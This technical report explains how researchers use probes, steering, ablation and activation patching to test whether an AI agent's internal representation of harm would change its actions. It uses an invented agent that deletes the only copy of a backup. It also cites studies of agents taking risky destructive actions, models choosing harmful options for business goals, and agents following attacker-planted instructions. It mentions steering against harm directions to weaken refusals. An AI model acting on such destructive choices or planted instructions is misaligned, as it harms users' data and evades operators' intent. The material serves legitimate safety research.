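# Steering and patching harm representations to test whether harm knowledge would change an AI agent's actions

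## What the test asks, and why reading the model's internals is not enough

Steering and patching are experiments on a language model's internal activity while it runs. An experimenter finds a pattern of activity that tracks a concept, then strengthens the pattern, removes it or copies it in from another run, and checks whether the output changes. When the concept is harm and the model is an AI agent about to act, the experiment tests whether knowledge of the harm would change what the agent does. Researchers have run such tests on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on Anthropic's Claude models.

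Agents sometimes take a harmful action even though their internal activity contains signs of the harm. The description "the agent knew and did it anyway" covers several different conditions, which need different fixes.

### An agent about to delete a backup

A language-model agent is a language model that can run programs, called tools, by writing commands. The model receives an instruction and a record of the session so far, then writes the next piece of text. If that text is a command to run a tool, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the record. An action is therefore text, and the model assigns a probability to each candidate action just as it does to each possible next word.

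The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an operator tells an agent to free 150 gigabytes on a server. The agent lists the largest folders and finds one of 180 gigabytes that nobody has opened for a year. Earlier in the session, it read a configuration file showing that copying to the off-site store stopped last spring, so the folder holds the only copy of a backup. The agent could compress some logs or ask the operator, but it is about to delete the folder.

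### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Qwen3-32B, one of three open-weight models studied in *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has 64 layers and a list of 5,120 numbers per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the stream as a shared channel. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to it in two steps. First, its attention part moves information between tokens, and then a second part transforms the information at each token separately. At any depth, the list is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added so far. An experimenter can also add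 numbers to the list, which changes the input to later layers.

A concept may correspond to a direction in this space, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the 5,120 entries. If so, how far the current list extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is active. A harm direction is one whose activity tracks whether the model's situation or action is harmful. If the model has one, it should be more active when the agent is about to delete the only copy of some data than when it is about to delete a duplicate.

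The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions is partly true. Simple classifiers can detect many concepts, and adding a single direction can change behaviour in the expected way, but some representations are curved or spread over several interacting parts. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They also warn that a direction that changes a behaviour need not be the only place where the model represents the concept, which matters when testing representations of harm.

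### Four explanations of the deletion

The agent may lack the knowledge, perhaps because it never opened the configuration file or because nothing in its training taught it that deleting the only copy of something is irreversible. The knowledge may be unretrieved, meaning that the model has it but it is not active when the model chooses the action. It may be under-weighted, meaning that it is active at the choice but has less effect than the same signal has in comparable cases. Or it may be outweighed, meaning that it is active and has its usual effect, but the pull towards the action is stronger.

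A toy calculation separates them. The action margin is the model's log-score (the logarithm of a probability) for the harmful action, deletion, minus its log-score for the alternatives, so the agent favours deletion when the margin is positive. Suppose the margin equals how strongly the task favours deletion minus the product of the harm signal's strength and its weight in the choice. Real models do not combine these quantities so simply, and the numbers here are invented.

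| Condition | Pull of the task | Harm signal | Weight | Action margin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that holds back | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | none |
| Lacks the knowledge | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | information |
| Unretrieved | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | reminders |
| Under-weighted | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | training on how choices use the knowledge |
| Outweighed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | training on priorities |

All four faulty agents delete the folder, and the margin alone does not distinguish them. Whether the signal is under-weighted or outweighed depends on what it does in other decisions, so someone has to choose comparable cases and justify the choice.

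Each fault needs a different remedy. An agent that lacks the knowledge needs the missing fact, which a reminder to be careful will not supply. An agent that fails to retrieve the knowledge may need only a prompt to check for other copies before it deletes anything. If the knowledge is under-weighted, more facts and reminders may improve the agent's description of the danger without preventing the deletion. Training would have to change how the signal affects the agent's choice. If the knowledge is outweighed, the agent uses the signal properly but is willing to give up too much for free disk space.

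All of these conditions are plausible. Models often fail to recall plain facts that they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them, but failed to recall 25–33% when the experimenters turned off step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall without it. The facts were about bands and places rather than harm, so the result shows that models can fail to retrieve stored knowledge, but not how often this explains a bad action.

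Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied cases closer to the backup example. In one scenario, a user's disk is nearly full and an agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. They tested nine models on 328 risky cases, each presented in three forms. The models called a case risky more than 98% of the time when the question described it in the abstract, and 78% of the time on average when they saw the full record of the agent's steps. They acted safely in only 5–26% of cases when placed in the agent's position just before the risky step. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones do better. The 98% figure may also overstate how well the models recognize risk, since every case was risky and a model inclined to answer "yes" would pass.

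The drop between the second form and the third could mean that the agent fails to retrieve its knowledge, even though it looks as if the agent ignores it. A question about risk reminds the agent of what it knows, and the third form doesn't include one. The drop therefore fits unretrieved knowledge as well as it fits the other two explanations in which the agent has the knowledge. Tang and colleagues also tried a prompt with safety guidelines, which raised the safe share from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 16% to 69% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The guidelines may have acted both as reminders and as new instructions about what matters most, and either would raise the safe share.

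The best behavioural evidence for the outweighed case comes from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). Models had to choose between an option that met a business goal but harmed people and a safe option that missed the goal. When asked separately which option was more harmful, the models gave ratings close to those of human judges, yet many still chose the harmful option. *ManagerBench* attributes this to flawed prioritisation. The separate ratings cannot establish that, for the reason just given, but two other results help. The models avoided the harmful option more often when it hurt a larger share of people, so the harm had some effect when the models made their choice. Adding an instruction that only the goal mattered also cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harm avoidance from 56% to under 1%. This fits the last row of the table, where a stronger pull outweighs the harm, though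 an instruction that strong might also have lowered the weight the model gave to the harm.

An agent's written reasoning narrows the possible explanations for an unsafe action a little further. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped 20 models at the decision point and scored the next written thought separately from the next action. The most common route to an unsafe action began with a thought that did not recognise the risk at all, which suggests that the model lacked the relevant knowledge or did not retrieve it. But even when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, spelled out the future consequences of the risk, about half of its actions were unsafe. A written thought can also omit a danger that the model represents internally, or mention one that does not affect its choice, which is why researchers are interested in the model's internals.

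### Information present and information used

Researchers usually read a model's internals with a probe. They record the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) in many situations, label each situation harmful or harmless, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights form a direction in activation space.

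Suppose a probe fitted on other deletions signals harm with high confidence just before the agent deletes the backup. This is evidence that the activations contain information about the harm. It counts against the first explanation, and somewhat against the second, since the information is present at the right moment. But the probe cannot establish whether the agent's choice depends on that information. An early layer may have written the information to the residual stream for another purpose, such as summarising the configuration file, and it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover". The probe may also have learned a correlate of harm, such as the word "backup" in the folder's name. A complex enough probe may even compute whether the deletion is harmful from information that the model never combines. As *Before the Choice* (2026)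 notes, Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated in 2021 that probes can score highly on properties that a model does not need for its task.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* how much the information a probe reads can differ from the information a model uses. They studied a probe for truth on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, which people can often interpret. They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-16 lists shared two features, and the two top-100 lists shared twelve. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only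 the probe relied on and 1% for 16 random ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own reading much more than removing the shared ones did. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the model, so even a direction the model uses can consist largely of features that matter more to the probe than to the answer.

Showing that a model uses information therefore requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2021, which removes the information a probe detects, lets the model continue running, and measures how its behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes their control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If removing the probed information causes a change that random removal does not, that is evidence that the model uses the information. If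 behaviour doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same output another way.

The two kinds of evidence can also agree. Li and colleagues studied a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, which shows that the information was present. When the researchers altered this internal board, the model's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this shift, not the probe result, as the evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the board it represents.

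### The counterfactual question

The question is whether the agent with the backup would act differently at this one decision if the harm signal were stronger or absent. The instruction, the session record, the model parameters and everything else would stay the same.

The test needs to both strengthen and remove the harm signal, because strengthening it tests whether the choice can respond to harm at all, while removing it tests whether the signal already present had any effect. Since the agent is already going to delete the folder, removing the signal cannot change its action from caution to deletion. Removal can still strengthen the agent's preference for deletion, so experimenters track the action margin as well as the action.

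The test requires everything else to stay equal, and a reminder in the prompt does not meet that condition. A sentence such as "check whether other copies exist" may strengthen the harm signal, but it also reveals that the operator cares about copies and suggests a next step. An intervention on the activations is at least intended to change only the harm signal, though experiments are needed to establish how closely it does so.

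Whether the agent knows about the harm is a separate question from whether that knowledge would change its actions. An agent that never opened the configuration file might well stop if an experimenter inserted a strong enough harm signal, because the experimenter would have supplied what the agent lacked. Stopping would show that such a signal can change the agent's choices, but not what the agent had learned. Conversely, an agent could have every relevant fact and still delete the folder however strong the signal was. An experimenter must therefore test the agent's knowledge directly, for example by copying the session just before the deletion and asking the copy what the folder holds and whether the data exist anywhere else.

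This test should use a lenient standard. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model reproduces it in at least one favourable context, and as known only if the model answers correctly under every phrasing they try. Under the standard for stored facts, one right answer about the folder is enough to reject the first explanation, so if the model gets one question wrong, there is reason to try another.

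## Finding a direction that represents harm

To strengthen or remove the harm signal, an experimenter first needs a direction to add or subtract. Researchers find one by averaging activations over examples, training a probe, searching a sparse autoencoder's features, or calculating which change in the activations would most alter the model's judgement of harm. Each method produces a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, but that vector may represent something other than harm.

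### Four methods

The simplest method is the difference of means. The experimenter runs the model on harmful and harmless examples, records the residual stream at one layer and one token, and averages each set. For layer *l*, the direction is

*v*(*l*) = *μ*(*l*, harmful) − *μ*(*l*, harmless)

where each *μ* is an average list of activations. If the stream had three entries and the averages were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the direction would be (2, 0, 0). The last entry cancels because it is the same in both sets. Anything that differs on average stays in, so if the harmful examples are short questions and the harmless ones are long instructions, the direction partly measures length. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, subtract within matched pairs, add up the differences and scale the result to length one. Pairing doesn't change where the direction points, since the average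 of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The benefit comes from choosing examples that match in everything except harm.

The weights of a linear probe fitted to the same examples can also serve as the direction. However, the probe can give a large weight to a small but reliable difference in the model's activity, such as one caused by a keyword, and little or no weight to a large but noisy one. It can therefore classify examples well even when its weights point in a different direction from the main difference in activity.

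Researchers can look for a harm direction without harm labels by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from a large body of text, then finding a feature that is active when harm is present. The feature's direction is the pattern it adds to the activations. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI method that narrowed the search by comparing a model before and after problematic fine-tuning and keeping the features whose activity differed most. The weak point is the feature's label, which usually comes from the texts that activate it. A feature labelled "harm" may mainly respond to dangerous words, and one labelled "risk" may also represent a negative emotional tone. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking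 descriptions, and in each group only one feature had a steering effect on the prompt they tried.

The gradient method starts from a judgement instead of a set of contrasting examples. Chen and colleagues asked models whether to allow or block an action and defined a judgement margin, log *p*(ALLOW) − log *p*(BLOCK). The gradient of this margin gives the rate at which the margin changes with each entry of the residual stream. Reversing the gradient's sign gives the direction that moves the judgement towards BLOCK fastest. The researchers scaled the gradient from each training scenario to length one, averaged the results, and fixed the direction before testing it on new scenarios. Because the method finds anything that changes the answer, the direction may partly favour the word "BLOCK" without changing the model's assessment of harm. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes,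 and a larger added vector can have a different effect. These directions barely changed which tool the models chose, so controlling a judgement does not guarantee controlling an action.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* combines several methods. It uses a gradient to find which changes in earlier activations would most affect a later refusal direction, selects the autoencoder features that align with that gradient, and steers with each one to test whether refusals change.

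### Choosing the token and the layer

The residual stream at a token contains information only from that token and earlier ones, so a direction for the harm of deleting the backup has to come from a token after the agent has read the configuration file. The most relevant token for the test is the last one before the agent writes its command, because information about the harm must be present there to affect the choice.

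Adding text to a prompt can make the harm signal easier to read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the user's message and applied their probe at the end of the instruction. They tested on 13 safety benchmarks, excluding each from training when testing on it, and measured AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. The instruction raised AUC by up to about four percentage points. On Llama and Gemma models, asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" helped as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain came from the format of the request. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe reads true harmfulness. They discard the added text before the model replies. A direction taken from that text may fit poorly at the token where an agent chooses an action, because the agent's prompt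 does not contain the instruction.

Middle layers usually work best. In Qwen3-4B, Jiao and Anderson's probe for unsafe agent sessions was most accurate at layer 22 of 36. The choice of layer can matter much more for steering. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) replayed, with steering, 111 sessions in which Qwen3 agents had carried out an instruction planted by an attacker. At the best setting, 68% of the agents dropped the attacker's action and continued the user's task. At 80% of the model's depth, only 2% did, although steering there moved the activations furthest along the direction. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers have already determined the action.

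An experimenter who tries many layers and reports the best one will overstate the result. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data. It keeps all examples of a given behaviour together so that near-copies cannot appear on both sides of the split.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Chat models refuse most of the requests that they represent as harmful, so a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may represent refusal rather than harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal in three open-weight chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it. The template is a few fixed markers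 that cue the model to reply.

The informative cases were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for refused harmful requests, so activations there mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for accepted harmless requests, so activations there mostly reflected whether the model refused. Leaving out the template markers cut Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59%, which suggests that much of the refusal signal forms at those markers.

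Zhao and colleagues took a difference of means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse harmless requests in 94% of cases at its best layer, layer 9, and the refusal direction did so in 100% at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, perhaps because harm is only one of the reasons these models refuse.

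Refusals alone cannot show what the harmfulness direction represents, because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction causes them. Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion task to separate the two. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as expected if it represents harm, while adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

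The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal in one task and to "Certainly" in the other. A fixed push towards certain words would not explain this, so it is good evidence that the direction affects how the model judges the request. The comparison with the refusal direction was not quite equal, because Zhao and colleagues applied the refusal direction to all tokens but the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. When they restricted the refusal direction to those earlier tokens in Qwen2, it had almost no effect, which fits the same conclusion.

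The harmfulness direction also depended on the kind of harm. On requests involving hate, harassment or violence, Qwen2 answered "No" every time when a direction computed from requests of the same kind was subtracted. It answered "No" 32% of the time with a direction from political campaigning requests, and 52% of the time with the average direction over all kinds of harm.

### What near-perfect probe scores measure

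In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found much less variety. They trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams and racial hate. They trained each one on ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The 55 directions were nearly parallel. In all but one layer, a single component accounted for 95% of their combined squared length.

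That component may represent whatever distinguishes Alpaca from other text, rather than harm, because all 55 probes used Alpaca for their harmless examples. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources but only 65% on prompts from two other datasets, and the words they scored as most harmful included "say" and "top". Steering against the shared direction still affected Llama's behaviour, cutting the success rate of an automated attack on its safeguards from 94% to 50%, but it left the attack's success rate on Qwen2 7B at 100%.

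Olmo 3 7B allows a more direct check, because its developers released copies saved throughout training. Maruyama and Pace computed difference-of-means directions in 39 of these copies for seven kinds of harm, using about 1,000 harmful prompts per kind and harmless prompts from Alpaca. AUC was already around 0.9 near the start of training, when the parameters were close to random and the model could not have understood any of the prompts. The directions must have been separating the datasets by their words or format.

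Maruyama and Pace then removed these cues. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUC in early copies fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near its ceiling for violence and privacy. The untrained copy's AUC fell to roughly chance only when the harmless test prompts kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones. Shuffling the training labels gave an average AUC of 0.51, so the high scores reflect a consistent difference between the datasets, though much of that difference is unrelated to harm.

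Directions from the earliest copies had high AUC, but steering the final model with them either made it incoherent or failed to control its refusals. Adding later directions could raise refusals from 31% to nearly 100%, but subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. The seven directions shared a common component but remained distinct, with privacy furthest from the rest. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results and makes it more likely that the single direction in the 55-probe study came partly from its small samples and shared Alpaca baseline.

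Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, identified some of the superficial cues. One of their probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% on prompts from its training sources but recognised only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in another dataset. They also replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these prompts malicious. After a language model rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, so it can serve as a quick check for such cues in any new set of examples.

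### When the harm is a side effect

All of these datasets consist of requests that are harmful or harmless in themselves. The operator's request to free disk space is harmless, and deleting a folder usually is too. This deletion is harmful only because of a line the agent read earlier in a configuration file, so a direction computed from requests for bombs and scams may not respond to it at all.

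Jiao and Anderson compared directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use, using records of agent sessions. For harmful content, they matched 258 pairs of sessions with the same scenario and tools, where the agent wrote something harmful in only one. For unsafe tool use, they used 180 pairs with identical messages and an identical final action. In the unsafe session of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called was missing information, such as what its parameters meant. The two directions were nearly at right angles through most layers of a Qwen and a Llama model, and each ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. Directions computed from separate halves of the same set of pairs had cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.87, so noise does not explain the difference. Jiao and Anderson classify destructive and irreversible operations as unsafe tool use, since their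 safety depends on what the user authorised and what happened earlier.

However, their tool-use direction is not ready to use on the backup, because it may represent ambiguity about a tool rather than harm. A vague parameter name is a different problem from losing the only copy of some data. The result is a reason not to assume that a direction from harmful requests covers harmful side effects. Their control is worth copying. When they removed the same information from a tool that the agent never called, the direction ranked the edited session higher only 54% of the time, compared with 98% when the agent called the edited tool.

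### Contrast pairs for the backup

A contrast pair for the backup should differ only in whether another copy exists. Changing only the configuration file does not guarantee this. For example, the file could show that off-site copying stopped last spring in one version of the session and ran last night in the other, while the instruction, the folder list and the agent's earlier steps stay the same. The difference between the average activations would then include the difference between "stopped" and "ran", so a direction for things that have stopped would look like a harm direction.

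A set of four sessions solves this. Suppose the server has two folders, "archive" and "media", and only one is large enough to free the space. The configuration file shows that copying stopped for one folder and continues for the other.

| | Copying stopped for "archive" | Copying stopped for "media" |
|---|---|---|
| "Archive" is the large folder | Deletion destroys the only copy | Deletion removes a duplicate |
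| "Media" is the large folder | Deletion removes a duplicate | Deletion destroys the only copy |

Each configuration file and each folder list appears in one harmful session and one harmless session. The experimenter averages the activations from the two harmful sessions and subtracts the average for the two harmless ones. Anything the configuration file or the folder list adds on its own cancels out. The remaining difference depends on their combination, which determines whether the folder the agent would delete is the one with no other copy.

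The direction might still represent a plan to hold back instead of harm. If the agent tends to ask the operator before destroying the only copy, the harmful sessions differ from the harmless ones in what the agent intends to do as well as in the consequence. Comparing harmful and harmless requests raises a similar problem, because models tend to refuse the harmful ones. The experimenter can keep only sets in which the agent deletes the folder in all four sessions. This favours cases where the harm signal is weak or has little effect, so the experimenter should also check whether sets in which the agent holds back give a similar direction.

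Alternatively, the direction might represent "only copy" instead of harm. To check, the experimenter can add sessions where the large folder holds the only copy of temporary files that the operator has marked as disposable. A harm direction should be less active in these sessions than in the backup sessions, while an only-copy direction should be about equally active in both.

The experimenter needs many sets of four, with different folder names, file formats and ways of recording the state of the backups. Chen and colleagues similarly varied names, tool labels and phrasing between their training and test scenarios, and removed words that gave away the answer.

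### Testing on unseen kinds of harm

A direction computed only from deletions may represent data loss instead of harm in general. To test this, the experimenter can build similar sets for other side effects, such as sending customer records to the wrong address, revoking access that a colleague needs, or restarting a server while others are using it. The experimenter then computes the direction and chooses the layer using all but one kind of harm. In pairs from the left-out kind, the experimenter counts how often the harmful session scores higher than the harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Running the same test on a word-counting classifier and on a copy of the model with random parameters shows whether wording alone can still distinguish the harmful sessions from the harmless ones.

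Probes usually score lower on data unlike their training examples. Jiao and Anderson's probe on Qwen3-4B averaged a macro-F1 of 81 on six benchmarks when its training data included examples from all of them, and 63 when they left out the tested benchmark. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and counts safe and unsafe sessions equally.) The model may still represent the unseen harm when a probe scores low. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's harmfulness signal that caught only 22% of the sexual content in an unfamiliar dataset. Adding about 50 examples of that kind raised the figure to 94%, so the information was in the activations, but the original examples had been too narrow for the detector to find it.

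In the backup case, the experimenter could use a data-loss direction and draw conclusions only about data loss. Averaging over several kinds of harm would support a broader claim but might weaken the effect on each, as it did for hate, harassment and violence in Qwen2.

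## Adding, removing and transplanting the harm signal during a decision

An experimenter with a harm direction can add to the harm signal, remove it, set it to a chosen level, or copy in activations from another run. Each method changes the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and the later layers then compute from the changed values.

### Four interventions on one small vector

Let *h* be the residual stream at the last token before the agent writes its command, and let *d* be the harm direction, scaled to length one. The dot product *h* · *d* measures the strength of the harm signal. For example, if the stream had only three entries, with *h* = (2, 1, 2) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the signal would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2. Suppose the signal averages 1 in sessions where the large folder is a duplicate and reaches 4 in a session where the folder list itself includes the words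 "only copy".

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, where *α* is the dose:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

A dose of 2 raises the signal from 2 to 4, and a negative dose would lower it. Ablation subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *d*, known as its projection:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

This sets the signal to zero, whatever its previous value. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to refusal directions, to make models refuse and to stop them from refusing.

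Zero is not necessarily a neutral value. In the example, harmless sessions average 1, so ablation leaves the agent with less of a harm signal than it has when deleting a duplicate. The experimenter can instead ablate and then add back a chosen amount *c*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d* + *cd*

With *c* = 1, the signal has its usual harmless value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes an earlier version of this step, in which Arditi and colleagues ablated a refusal direction, added back the full difference of means, and saw refusals return. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the autoencoder computes the current activity *f*, and the experimenter adds (*c* − *f*)*d*, where *d* is now the feature's direction.

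Activation patching replaces *h* with the model's state at the same point in a matched run, called the donor. If the donor is the "only copy" session and its state is (4, 2, 1), the agent continues from that state. A narrower version copies only the strength of the donor's harm signal, which means setting *c* to 4.

| Intervention | New state | Harm signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 2) | 2 |
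| Steering with a dose of 2 | (3.2, 2.6, 2) | 4 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 |
| Setting the signal to 1 | (1.4, 0.2, 2) | 1 |
| Patching the whole state | (4, 2, 1) | 4 |
| Patching only the harm signal | (3.2, 2.6, 2) | 4 |

Steering and the narrower patch give the same result here only because the signal started at 2. If it had started at 3, the same dose would raise it to 5, while the patch would still set it to 4. Patching the whole state also changes the third entry, which is unrelated to the harm direction. In a real model, that change could include anything else that differs between the two sessions.

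### What each intervention can show

Steering tests whether a stronger harm signal is enough to change an agent's action in a given session. Adding a vector can change which tool a model calls. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averaged a model's activations for each tool and added the difference between two tools' averages. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56–78% of held-out tool pairs. However, those directions represented the tools themselves, and a harm direction may influence the call much less.

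Ablation removes the existing harm signal to test whether it affects the agent's decision. This test can be more informative in a session like the backup one where the agent asks the operator before deleting the folder. If the agent deletes the folder without asking once the signal is removed, its caution depended on the signal.

Patching tests whether a state the model itself produced has the effect, which answers the objection that steering may create a state no real session would. Chen and colleagues used patching alongside their gradient directions. They wrote 60 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether policy allowed the action. They then swapped the whole residual stream between the two scenarios in each pair, in both directions, just before the model gave its safety judgement.

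Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of patching test different things. Copying a state from the cautious run into the run that ends in deletion tests whether that state is sufficient for caution, while copying in the other direction tests whether the cautious run needed it. Suppose the agent holds back only when it represents both that the folder is the only copy and that the operator wants the data. If the deletion run lacks both, the agent still deletes the folder when only one is restored, but removing either one from the cautious run leads to deletion. If instead either of two warning signals is enough for caution, restoring one prevents deletion, but removing one from the cautious run changes nothing. An experimenter who patches in only one direction could therefore miss the signal in one of these cases.

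A patch can only trace differences between the two sessions, so the choice of donor determines what it can reveal. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend swapping key words for similar ones of the same length rather than corrupting the input with random noise. In GPT-2 XL, the layers that seemed to store a fact stood out two to five times as sharply with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. For the backup, the donor could be a session whose folder list has the note "only copy" beside the large folder, and a second donor could have the same note beside the small one. If only the first donor makes the agent hold back, the effect must depend on more than the words "only copy".

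### Which tokens, which layers, and before or after reasoning

Chen and colleagues changed a single state, at the last token of the prompt. This comes closest to the counterfactual question because the agent has already read the whole session normally. But it is a weak way to remove a signal, since later layers can recover the same information from earlier tokens. *Before Retrieval Begins* ablates the direction more thoroughly, removing it at every layer, token and generation step.

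Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering at every token, sometimes at several layers. This lets the signal affect the action at many points, but it also changes how the model interprets the session. An agent steered towards harm while reading the configuration file may interpret the file differently, so a changed action might not be due to steering at the decision itself. Steering every token can also make the output less fluent. In one comparison in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), it raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, from 23 to 49, while steering a fifth of the tokens raised it only to 27. A reasonable compromise for the backup is to leave the recorded session unsteered and steer only from the decision token onwards.

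The best layer for reading a signal may be a poor one for changing it. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) examines how seven models chose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. It reports that the classifier's accuracy stayed level across the middle layers while the effect of steering dropped sharply. Li and Li read the signal at one layer, then ran the input again and steered at an earlier one. An experimenter who steers at several layers should also track the total amount added, since each layer adds to the same stream. Adding the same vector at three layers contributes about three times as much as adding it at one.

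Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the experimenter can intervene before or after that reasoning. If the intervention comes before, the agent may write something different, such as a plan to look for other copies, and then act on that text. This measures the total effect of the signal. Keeping the recorded reasoning and intervening after it measures the effect on the command alone, which may be small when the reasoning already ends with a decision to delete the folder. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote the same judgement, "BLOCK", into every run so that their intervention could not affect the action by changing the judgement's text. Trying both placements makes sense because an agent might respond to a harm signal only by thinking for longer.

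### Scaling the dose

The same value of *α* can have almost no effect in one model and overwhelm another. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measured the typical distance between a model's average states for different groups of medical concepts, which was 18 in Qwen3-8B and 667 in Gemma 3 4B. An *α* large enough to steer Qwen changed 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction. An *α* scaled to Gemma's own distances changed 118. Without the count of changed answers, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence that the concept did not matter.

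One solution is to state the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length at that layer, as Anthropic does. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) takes the typical length from neutral prompts, so a strength of 0.10 adds a vector about a tenth as long as the stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also reports each push relative to the layer's typical scale, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of the particular state it is changing. These fractions allow comparisons between layers and models, but they don't show whether the harm signal itself is at a level the model ever reaches without steering, because most of the stream's length is unrelated to harm.

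A better unit for that is the gap between ordinary harmless and harmful sessions. In the example, the gap is 4 − 1 = 3, so a dose of 2 is two-thirds of it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) converts the doses that flipped a model between refusing and complying into this kind of unit, where 1 is the full difference between the average refusing and complying states. The median prompt flipped at a dose between 0.7 and 2.5, depending on the vector and the set of prompts, so a dose of 1 was often too small to change the outcome. When only a larger dose works, the action can respond to the direction, but perhaps not at any strength that arises in practice.

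An experimenter can also set a minimum signal for every session. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculates the smallest dose needed to raise a probe's reading to a target, and adds nothing if the reading is already at or above it. With a target of 4, the backup session would get a dose of 2, and a session already at 5 would get none.

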